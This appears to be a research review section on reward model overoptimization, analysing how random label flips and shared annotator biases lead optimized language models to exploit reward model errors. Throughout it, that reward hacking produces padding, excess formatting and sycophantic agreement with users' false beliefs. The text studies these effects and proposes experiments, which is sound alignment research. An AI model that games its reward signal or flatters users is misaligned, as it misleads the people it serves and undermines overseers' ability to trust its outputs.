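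*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says the regressional type is the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. For simple noise, that means multiplying every score by λ, which corrects the predicted gold reward but doesn't change which answer ranks first. When some scores are less reliable than others, the correction would change which answer ranks first. A developer who could recognize the bad 5% of answers in the example would expect a gold reward of −1 from each of them, whatever its score, and would seldom pick one. The uneven case has features of both types, since the errors are pure noise but the highest scores come from a group in which score is unrelated to gold reward.

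Extremal Goodhart doesn't require any noise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible answers:

| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy scores C highest because the proxy partly rewards a spurious feature. Best-of-4 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, since four samples usually include A and rarely include C. Best-of-100 lowers average acceptability to 0.47.

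Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In the extremal case, longer answers are better throughout the training data, and the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even at lengths where it isn't. In the causal case, informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative. They expect causal Goodhart to behave much like regressional Goodhart, so it would mostly waste optimization. If readers dislike padding, it would presumably lower true quality as well.

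Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality in their experiments to the reward model's failures on answers outside its training distribution, which they class as extremal Goodhart. They link these failures to the coefficient β in their fitted curves, and they link regressional Goodhart to the gap between α and the faster growth of the proxy reward. Larger proxy reward models have a smaller β, which is consistent with their being more robust on unusual answers.

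This attribution is plausible, but it wasn't tested directly, and uneven reliability would produce a similar rise and fall. With best-of-n, the answers described as "outside the training distribution" are only rare within it, because they come from the same language model that wrote the training answers. The 90,000 training pairs contained 180,000 answers. Only about 180 of these would be among the top 0.1% that best-of-1,000 tends to select, and they would be scattered over many prompts.

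If sparse data is the problem, collecting new labels on the optimized model's answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The α term would stay the same. They assume that α and β don't change between rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

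### How random label flips could cause a decline

Random flips don't favor bad answers, and with unlimited labels they mainly shrink the learned margins. But with limited labels, some answers receive more favorable flips than others by chance. The resulting reward errors should be largest for kinds of answer that annotators rarely compared. If those kinds also tend to be bad, the reward model would resemble the one in the uneven-reliability example, and heavy optimization would select the bad answers whose rewards were raised most by chance. This is a hypothesis, and the examples below show only that it could happen.

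*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a minimal case with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the training loss keeps falling as the third answer's score rises toward infinity, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives that answer. Flipping 25% of the labels would raise the chance of this failure from 27% to 38%. With noiseless labels, the failure couldn't happen because the third answer would always lose to the first.

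A less extreme example separates the effect of flips from that of ordinary disagreement. Suppose annotators compare every kind of answer with the same reference answer, and the reward model gives each kind its own score. One common kind is better than the reference by 2 and has thousands of comparisons. Another 100 kinds are rare, each worse than the reference by 1 and with 10 comparisons.

| | Bradley–Terry labels | With another 25% flipped |
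|---|---|---|
| Score of the good, common kind | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Most wins by any rare kind (usually) | 6 or 7 out of 10 | 7 or 8 out of 10 |
| Score of that rare kind | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.8 or 1.4 |
| Chance that a rare kind outscores the good one | Less than 1% | About 99% |

The flips give bad answers more lucky wins and lower the good answer's score, so fewer lucky wins are enough to beat it. With a small n, selection would still mostly pick the good kind because the rare kinds seldom turn up, but with a large n it would usually find an overrated one. More labels would solve the problem, since with 1,000 comparisons for each rare kind, the chance of a rare kind outscoring the good kind would be negligible.

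A real reward model shares parameters across all kinds of answers instead of learning a separate score for each, so thousands of other comparisons can outweigh a few unlucky labels. Zhu and colleagues also train to the exact minimum of the loss, whereas developers often stop after a single pass over the data. Both differences should make the effect smaller, but by how much can't be determined from theory alone.

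Evenly spread comparisons should also prevent most of this harm. In a theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues, annotators compare every pair within a fixed set of answers once, so 300,000 labels cover about 774 answers with 773 comparisons each. Bradley–Terry noise changes the constant in their guaranteed gain but not how the gain grows with the number of labels. Their policy also never has to choose among answers that annotators hardly compared, where random noise seems most likely to be dangerous.

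Pan and colleagues describe a similar mechanism as an established problem. They write that reward models memorize erroneous labels and that the optimized model then exploits the resulting blind spots. They support this by citing their estimates of how many labels are noisy, but those estimates don't measure what happens during optimization.

Experiments with injected noise could test three predictions of the hypothesis. Flipped labels should do little harm under light optimization and more under heavy optimization, even after accounting for the information they destroy. Extra comparisons of rare answers should help more than the same number of comparisons of common ones. Reward models trained on copies of the same dataset with labels flipped independently should overrate different answers, whereas errors tied to a feature such as length would recur in every copy.

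## Experiments that add random label noise and then optimize

In most experiments that flip labels at random and then optimize, the flips make overoptimization start earlier or become more severe, though the gold reward can fall even when the labels are clean. It is still unclear whether flips do any harm beyond removing information, because most of these experiments used the same number of labels in the noisy and clean datasets, which left the noisy ones with less information.

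### Human annotators, a noisy simulation and a consistent one

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator in which language models take the place of human annotators. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, had it write two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and collected labels on these pairs from three sources:

- Crowdworkers who had passed a test of how well they agreed with the researchers.
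- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which used GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model Davinci003 with various prompts. The researchers replaced half of the pool's labels with coin tosses, which flips 25% of them.
- One GPT-4 prompt, with no randomness in how GPT-4 chose its output.

They trained a reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and optimized against it with PPO and with best-of-n up to n = 1,024. Then they measured how often the resulting answers beat Davinci003's. Crowdworkers judged the models trained on human labels, the pool without label flips judged those trained on the noisy pool's labels, and GPT-4 judged those trained on its own labels.

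With human labels or labels from the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued, but with GPT-4's labels it kept rising. Agreement rates wouldn't have predicted this difference, because the GPT-4 prompt matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and another person matched that vote 66% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that variability in the human labels had degraded the reward model. To see which part of their simulation mattered, they used best-of-n to test labels from GPT-4 and from a pool of 13 annotators, each with and without random flips. Win rates kept rising with n for both sources without flips but declined with them, most strongly for the pool. Random flips therefore contributed more to the decline than having 13 different annotators.

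They also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced a decline. The noisy pool therefore resembles the human labels partly by design. The resemblance shows that random flips can reproduce the pattern seen with human labels, but not that random errors caused that pattern.

The researchers then asked people to judge models trained on simulated labels:

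| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Before optimization | 44% |
| PPO, noisy pool | 43% |

With 805 test instructions, each figure has a standard error of a little under 2 percentage points, so the gap between 50% and 43% is probably real. Noise may not explain all of the gap, because the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4.

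Human judges found no improvement from training on the noisy pool, but when the pool itself was the judge, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. A gold standard that shares its preferences with the training labels can show a large gain that people don't see. The GPT-4 result has the same problem. A rising win rate under GPT-4 doesn't rule out a decline under human judges, who evaluated only one fairly early checkpoint of that model.

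### Whether the simulated noise matched the human noise

Dubois and colleagues measured variability by how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. If each label is wrong independently with probability ε, the majority of three is wrong with probability $m = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$, and the disagreement is

$$\varepsilon(1-m) + (1-\varepsilon)m$$

Solving for ε gives a rough flip rate for each source, relative to that source's own consensus:

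| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 20% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 34% |

The noisy pool was noisier than the crowdworkers because flipping 25% of its labels added to the disagreement it already had. Flipping about 12% would have matched the crowdworkers. Flipping 17.5% would have raised the disagreement to about 0.39, above the human level, yet the win rate didn't decline at 17.5%.

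This simulation suggests that the crowdworkers made too few errors to cause the decline if those errors were purely random. Something else about the human labels may have mattered, such as a consistent bias in the errors. The judges could also explain the difference, since people may penalize faults in heavily optimized answers that the simulated annotators overlook. The calculation is approximate because it treats every pair as equally hard, but it gives some reason to think that the amount of noise isn't the whole explanation.

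### Ensembles trained on flipped labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold reward experiment with open models and added label noise. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences. It labeled answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers made one dataset with these labels and another with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against these proxies using PPO and best-of-n, with n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats).

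They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human annotators, who they say typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. If two annotators each make errors independently at a 25% rate, they agree 62.5% of the time, near the low end of that range.

The study focused mainly on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same labels but in different orders and with different random starting values. In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, selecting by the average of the five scores led to overoptimization when 25% of the labels were flipped, but not when the labels were clean.

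Averaging cancels errors that differ between ensemble members, such as those caused by the order of the data. But all five members were trained on the same flipped labels, so averaging would tend to leave in place any mistakes they learned from those flips. This may be why the average stopped being safe when the labels were noisy, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

Coste and colleagues found that overoptimization of single reward models in best-of-n was difficult to observe without label noise, so they flipped 25% of the labels to highlight it when they reproduced the earlier results on model and dataset size. Some of their five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels did overoptimize, but the one with the highest loss on held-out pairs didn't. Small differences in held-out loss therefore don't predict which proxy will overoptimize, and an experiment with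 one proxy per condition could easily give the wrong answer.

The researchers also measured how much the five members disagreed about the answers that PPO produced. When PPO optimized the average score, the variance between members changed as follows:

| Labels | Variance at the start | Growth during training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Small | Almost 3 times |
| 25% flipped | Much higher | About 2.5 times |

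The variance grew by about the same proportion with clean and noisy labels. The flips mainly made the members disagree more from the start. Compressed margins alone would have made the scores more similar, so the higher variance suggests that the flips also added error to the scores. The variance probably understates that error, because members trained on the same flips can make the same mistakes.

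The best KL penalties also suggest that label flips did more than compress the rewards. For the averaged ensemble, the final gold reward was highest with a penalty of 0.01 when labels were clean and 0.1 when they were noisy. If flips had only compressed the rewards, a given penalty would have restrained the policy more, so the best penalty should have been smaller with noisy labels. This evidence is modest, since the researchers tried only a few penalties and used 0.01 for single reward models in both conditions. Preventing overoptimization of a single noisy reward model with the penalty alone required a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward.

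### How the best achievable reward depends on the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues studied how much gold reward a dataset can support, and whether noise changes the answer. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction $p$ of the answers are relevant to any given prompt. If the dataset has $M$ comparisons and the policy's KL divergence from the original model is at most $K$, the expected gain in gold reward can't exceed

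$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies even to someone who knows every gold reward. Staying close to the original model leaves little room to concentrate on the best answers, so the largest possible gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ applies however far the policy moves from the original model. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $k$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean, so the expected gain is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, which is the first limit with $\log(2pM)$ in place of $K$.

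This argument does not depend on the labels, so the upper limit is the same for clean labels, noisy labels and coin tosses. To show that real labels can approach the limit, the researchers construct a dataset containing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. Clean labels on these pairs give a perfect ranking. For labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, they rank answers by their share of wins and prove that the loss from ranking mistakes shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

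The proof provides little reassurance about datasets of realistic size. When the scale of the label noise equals σ, the proven bound on the loss doesn't fall below one standard deviation of reward until there are more than $10^{35}$ answers. The actual loss is presumably far smaller, but only experiments can show by how much.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters for a single pass, and tested them on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the noisy condition, they kept the pairs, their order and the starting model the same, and sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. They then fitted the peak gold reward with $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$:

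| Proxy size | Variance explained, clean labels | Variance explained, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| 4 billion | 97.2% | Not tested |

These figures are for best-of-n, but reweighting answers by the exponential of their proxy reward gave similar results. The same formula therefore describes growth with both clean and noisy labels, although log M without the square root fitted slightly better (95.4%) for the noisy 0.6-billion-parameter proxy.

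The formula can fit well in both conditions even if noise does harm. The researchers estimated $a$ and $b$ separately for each condition, so noise could halve every peak without changing the share of variance explained. The formula also describes only the height of the peak, so it can hold whether the gold reward later falls steeply or stays level. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels follow the formula less closely because it takes more data for the noise to average out.

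Their 33.6% noise rate is also milder than it sounds, because Bradley–Terry reversals fall mostly on close pairs. The flips that Coste and colleagues added affect clear-cut pairs as often as close ones, so the two experiments don't compare different rates of the same kind of noise.

### Why clean labels led to a decline in some experiments

Gao and colleagues measured a decline with clean labels, while Dubois and colleagues saw one only after flipping some. A later experiment by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, helps reconcile these results. They reused the answers and gold scores from Coste and colleagues' experiment and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on datasets of four sizes, from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. They trained on each size with 0% and with 25% of labels flipped, using four random seeds per setting. With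 clean labels, the gold reward sometimes rose and then fell. This pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels and more apparent with less data.

| Best-of-n experiment | Labels | Proxy parameters | Most answers per prompt | Decline with clean labels | Decline with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 90,000 | 3 million to 3 billion | 60,000 | Yes | Not tested |
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 | 7 billion | 1,024 | No | Yes |
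| Coste and colleagues | 46,000 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 12,500 | In some proxies | Yes |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 10,000 to 80,000 | 44 million | 12,600 | Sometimes | Yes, more pronounced |

The number of labels can't explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with more data, so a reward model trained on 10,000 clean labels should have been more likely to show a decline than one trained on 90,000.

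Proxy size is a better candidate. The AlpacaFarm reward models were more than twice as large as the largest proxy in the 2022 experiment, and larger proxies lose gold reward more slowly as optimization continues. But size can't be the full explanation either, because Coste and colleagues used proxies well within the 2022 range and still had trouble seeing a decline with clean labels.

They attributed this to the limited range of n, which is plausible because the curve is so flat near its peak. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the peak is at $d^\star$, the best-of-n formula can be rewritten as

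$$R(d) = R(d^\star)\left[1 - \left(\frac{d-d^\star}{d^\star}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the gold reward peaks at n = 150, where $d^\star$ is about 2. At n = 1,024, $d$ is only 2.44, and the formula predicts a loss of about 5% of the peak gain. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-1,024 raised the simulated win rate by about 8 points. If win rates behaved like gold reward, a 5% loss would be about 0.4 points, well below the standard error of 1.7 points. AlpacaFarm could therefore have missed a decline with clean labels, even one that began long before n = 1,024.

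The evaluators also differed. The AlpacaFarm judges recorded only whether an answer beat Davinci003's, so an answer that already lost could get much worse without affecting the win rate. An average gold score depends on how bad each answer is, so if heavy optimization occasionally selects a terrible answer, the average will fall by more than the win rate.

Most likely, clean labels also lead to a decline eventually, and flipping labels makes it start earlier. If so, an experiment that covers a short range of n with a large proxy and an insensitive measure will find a decline only when the labels are noisy.

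Most studies that used reinforcement learning found that label noise worsens results. *InfoRM* (2024) compared 1.4-billion-parameter proxies trained with and without label noise, and found that the standard reward model became much less stable with noise and notably overoptimized. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% noise to the labels for a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, and every algorithm it tested ended with a lower gold reward than without the noise. In a best-of-n test by Wu, with n only up to 64, randomly flipping labels shrank the gain, and flipping 50% of them eliminated it.

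Experiments that flip the rewards directly, in tasks with checkable answers, have given less consistent results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to the clean-reward level at noise levels up to 30% in most settings, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable drops in performance at 20% to 30%. We can infer little about reward model overoptimization from either result, because these tasks have no learned reward whose errors a policy could exploit.

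### Noise or lost data

Near a tie, labels with flip rate ε carry only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as clean ones. Applied to the 10,000 labels in AlpacaFarm's test of different flip rates, this gives:

| Flip rate | Equivalent number of labels without flips | Decline in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | About 4,200 | No |
| 25% | 2,500 | Yes |
| 35% | 900 | Yes |

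Nobody trained a reward model on 2,500 unflipped labels from the pool. If such a model had shown the same decline, the flips would have mattered only because they reduced the amount of useful data. The labels also contained errors before the flips, so the true equivalents are probably smaller.

Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In AlpacaFarm, the decline first appeared at a flip rate that left the equivalent of about 2,500 labels. The models and tasks were different, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but the AlpacaFarm experiment may have had close to the minimum usable amount of data.

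There is also a weak argument on the other side. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL divergence in line with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so the best n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels. Losing three quarters of the information should then reduce the best n by a factor of about 4. In AlpacaFarm, win rates without label flips were still rising at n = 1,024, while the researchers put the best n in their experiments at around 16. If that figure applies to the noisy pool, the best n fell by a factor of at least 64.

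This could mean that flipped labels do more harm than the loss of data explains. But the recommendation comes from an idealized model that leaves out constants, and win rates are too imprecise to locate a peak accurately. The rule might also fail when a dataset is barely large enough to train a reward model.

The experiment by Khalaf and colleagues comes closest to separating the two explanations, although they didn't design it for that purpose. By the same formula, 80,000 labels with 25% flips are equivalent to about 20,000 clean ones, and they trained proxies on both. With the clean labels, they report that the gold reward rose and then fell. With the noisy labels, they describe at least one case in which the gold reward fell or stayed level at small and medium n and then rose at large n.

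If noisy labels were equivalent to fewer clean ones, these curves should have looked alike. But each condition had only four seeds, and the late rise also appeared with 20,000 noisy labels, so it may be due more to chance differences between proxies. In some other runs, the gold reward fell as soon as n exceeded 1. The researchers left these patterns for future work and didn't compare the two conditions directly.

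The studies that used reinforcement learning have the same limitation. Most of them flip labels to test a remedy, and a fixed dataset is reasonable for that purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes uniform flips of a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares methods by win rates at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. Win rates at the end of training can show which method performs best under noise, but not whether a policy had passed its peak performance or how it would have done with fewer clean labels.

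### An experiment that could tell them apart

A matched experiment would compare proxies trained on noisy labels with proxies that learned equally much from clean ones. It would need at least four conditions:

| Condition | Pairs | Labels per pair | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Flipped | 40,000 | 1 | 25% |
| Fewer clean labels | 10,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Repeated noisy labels | 10,000 | 4 | 25% |

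The difference between the clean and flipped conditions is the total effect of noise, which existing experiments measure. Comparing the flipped condition with the smaller clean dataset shows whether noise does harm beyond the lost information.

The flipped dataset in that comparison covers four times as many answers, which could protect against overoptimization and hide some of the harm from noise. The condition with repeated noisy labels controls for coverage by using the same 10,000 pairs as the smaller clean dataset, and it has about the same amount of information near a tie. If the gold reward still peaked lower or at a smaller n with the repeated noisy labels, coverage couldn't be the reason.

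The figure of 10,000 is only a starting point. The formula for lost information assumes Bradley–Terry labels and close pairs, so the gold model should sample its labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always preferring the higher score. The researchers should then rescale all scores to undo uniform compression, and adjust the size of the smaller clean dataset until its proxies have the same loss on clean held-out pairs as the proxies trained on flipped labels. They should also keep the number of training steps similar, because several passes over a noisy dataset give a reward model more chances to memorize the flipped labels, which could affect the result.

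Experiments should report the whole curve of gold reward against n, including where it peaks and how far it falls afterwards. For reinforcement learning, researchers should compare the curves at equal KL divergence, not at equal penalty weight. Each seed should have its own label flips and its own sample of pairs. Four or five seeds per condition probably wouldn't be enough, since Coste and colleagues found that some clean proxies overoptimized and others didn't.

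The experiment wouldn't have to use much computing. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 chips to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, but a dataset of such answers with their gold scores already exists, and Khalaf and colleagues have reused it. The remaining work would be to train a few hundred small proxies and score the existing answers with them.

The same data could test the prediction that extra labels help most on rarely compared answers. Researchers could make two copies of the flipped dataset and add 5,000 noisy labels to each, using randomly chosen pairs in one copy and pairs that include an answer near the top of the proxy's ranking in the other. They could then see which set of labels delays the decline more.

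## Errors that annotators share

Annotators often make the same mistakes because they share a preference for some feature of an answer, such as length, tidy formatting or agreement with the user. A reward model learns to treat that feature as quality, and collecting more labels doesn't correct the error. Optimization then produces more of the feature, and true quality falls once the harm from the excess outweighs the other gains from optimization. Experiments clearly show that optimization increases such features, but there is less direct evidence that shared errors in human labels cause quality to decline.

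### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Let $r$ be the true reward and $f$ a feature such as length. Suppose annotators choose as if the reward were $r + bf$, where $b$ is the strength of their shared bias. If two answers differ by $\Delta r$ in true reward and $\Delta f$ in the feature, annotators prefer the first with probability $\sigma(\Delta r + b\,\Delta f)$. A Bradley–Terry reward model recovers the log-odds of the choices, so with unlimited labels it learns

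$$\hat r = r + bf$$

The labels don't reveal that the second term is an error. The annotators may all work independently, and the Bradley–Terry model still fits their choices perfectly.

In the earlier example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, annotators choose the more comforting of two equally good answers 53% of the time, which corresponds to $b \approx 0.12$. An estimate of $b$ from $M$ labels on pairs like this has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{M}$. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore narrows the estimate from 0.12 ± 0.06 to 0.12 ± 0.006 but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

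Hiring more annotators helps only if their tastes differ. If some like long answers more than others do, a larger group averages out those differences but doesn't change the average taste. Majority voting doesn't reduce the bias relative to quality either. With five votes per pair, a 53% preference becomes 55.6% and $b$ rises from 0.12 to 0.23, but voting also increases the true margins of close pairs by about the same factor.

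A preference for a feature isn't always a bias, since longer answers, for example, often contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore tests reward models on math questions, where a correct answer can be short or long, and holds that extra length shouldn't change the reward when correctness stays the same. Similarly, $b$ covers only the part of annotators' preference for length that true quality doesn't explain.

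### When true reward starts to fall

Under a KL penalty of weight κ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\kappa}$. With $t = 1/\kappa$, so that a larger $t$ means stronger optimization, the average true reward is

$$E_t[r] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\, r(y)\, e^{t\hat r(y)}}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\hat r(y)}}$$

Differentiating this with the quotient rule gives $E_t[r\hat r] - E_t[r]\,E_t[\hat r]$, which is the covariance of the true and learned rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same result for any bounded property of an answer. Substituting $\hat r = r + bf$ gives

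$$\frac{d}{dt}E_t[r] = \mathrm{Var}_t(r) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(r,f)$$

The variance is never negative, so true reward can fall only if the feature and quality are negatively correlated strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first. The subscripts indicate that the variance and covariance are computed over the current policy's answers, so a test on the original model's answers gives only the rate at $t = 0$.

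If quality and the feature are independent among the original model's answers, they stay independent at every $t$, because the weight is the product of $e^{tr}$ and $e^{tbf}$. Their covariance stays at zero, and true reward is the same as an unbiased reward model would achieve at the same $t$. The bias still moves the policy further from the original model, so true reward is lower at a given KL divergence, but it doesn't decline as $t$ increases.

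True reward can rise and then fall only if the relation between quality and the feature changes as the feature increases. For example, extra length adds useful detail up to a point and then becomes padding. Suppose length is normally distributed under the original model, $f$ is length in standard deviations above that model's average, and true reward is $f - f^2/4$, which is highest at $f = 2$. With $b = 1$, the learned reward is $2f - f^2/4$, which is highest at $f = 4$. The policy's lengths stay normally distributed, with mean $4t/(2+t)$ and variance $2/(2+t)$.

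| t | Average length | Var(r) | b Cov(r, f) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

True reward peaks at $t \approx 2.3$, soon after the average length passes the ideal. At the start, longer answers are better, so a developer who checked the original model's answers would conclude that rewarding length helps.

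In this example, a bias of size $b$ leaves true reward at $1 - b^2$ after optimization. A bias of 0.12 lowers true reward by only 0.014, while any bias above about 1.1 leaves the optimized model worse than the original. A small bias does more harm when true reward penalizes the feature only weakly, because the optimized model produces much more of the feature before the loss of quality outweighs the bias.

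Shapira and colleagues show that a similar formula holds for best-of-n, which changes the average of any property by $n$ times the property's covariance with $u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the original model's answers with a lower learned reward. As $n$ grows, $u^{n-1}$ is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on what those few answers are like.

### Length and formatting

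Human labels favor certain features. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In a different set of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. These gaps don't measure $b$, because some of the longer answers were presumably better.

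Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the features from quality. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each of five features, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority vote with the choices of reward models trained on the Skywork dataset, as many open reward models are. They then examined 2,500 of Skywork's labels for patterns that might explain the reward models' choices. When only one answer in a pair was structured, for instance as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

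On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The pattern varied a lot between features:

- Reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly agreed, so this taste isn't clearly an error.
- They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.
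- Their rate of choosing the more sycophantic version was similar to people's.

Annotators chose answers with jargon slightly more often in the training data, but they liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. A likely explanation is that the training answers with jargon were better in other ways, and the reward model attributed part of their advantage to the jargon. A reward model can therefore learn a term like $bf$ from annotators who have no such bias. More labels on similar pairs wouldn't remove this error if jargon remains easier for the reward model to detect than the real advantage. The evidence is limited because there were only 100 pairs per feature and the rewritten answers may differ from ordinary ones in unintended ways.

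Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor a particular format. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, removed all examples of the feature they were testing, and added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had bold text. They then tested the reward model on 200 pairs that were identical except for the bold text. Without the added pairs, it favored the bold version 57.5% of the time. Adding 0.14%, 0.35% and 0.70% biased pairs raised this to 61%, 66% and 88%. For lists, adding 0.70% raised the rate from 51% to 77.5%.

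The largest addition of bold pairs was only about 500 labels, but it had a large effect because no other labels in the dataset carried information about bold text. If 500 extra labels had instead favored longer answers, and the other 71,600 pairs all differed in length but showed no preference for it, longer answers would win 50.3% of comparisons and $b$ would be about 0.014. The bias depends on the share of wrong labels among pairs that differ in the feature, not the share in the whole dataset, so a dataset with a tiny overall flip rate can still contain a strong bias toward a rare feature.

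The biases grew when Zhang and colleagues optimized language models against these reward models. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The researchers then trained the language model on those pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which doesn't use the reward model again. Bold text and lists became more common, even with the reward model trained without injected pairs. PPO and a repeated form of DPO, which both keep scoring new answers during training, increased the formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

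These experiments show that optimization produces more of a favored feature, but not that the answers got worse. Zhang and colleagues tracked their models' progress on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 preferred the bold version in 89.5% of their test pairs. A judge that shares the reward model's bias toward formatting can't reveal the point where more formatting makes answers worse.

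### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a better test, because agreeing with a false belief is an error in itself. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. An answer that agrees is wrong, whatever its other qualities. If annotators tend to reward agreement, optimization should make such answers more common.

Shapira and colleagues derive that, under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's mistake have a higher average learned reward than answers that correct it. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between these averages equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer in pairs with one answer of each kind.

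The original model's behavior also matters. Suppose every agreeing answer gets 0.12 more reward than every correcting one. With $t = 10$, a model that originally agrees with the false belief half the time will agree 77% of the time, while one that originally agrees 1% of the time will agree about 3% of the time. A language model that already answers correctly, even when a user disagrees, is therefore partly protected from its annotators' bias.

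Averages can be misleading when a few answers have extreme rewards. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Annotators choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.08. Very weak optimization therefore reduces sycophancy, because it mostly removes the terrible answers. Once those are nearly gone, the other agreeing answers have the advantage, and stronger optimization increases sycophancy. In this example, the change comes well before $t = 1$. Shapira and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, where a few corrections with very high rewards make sycophancy fall under strong optimization.

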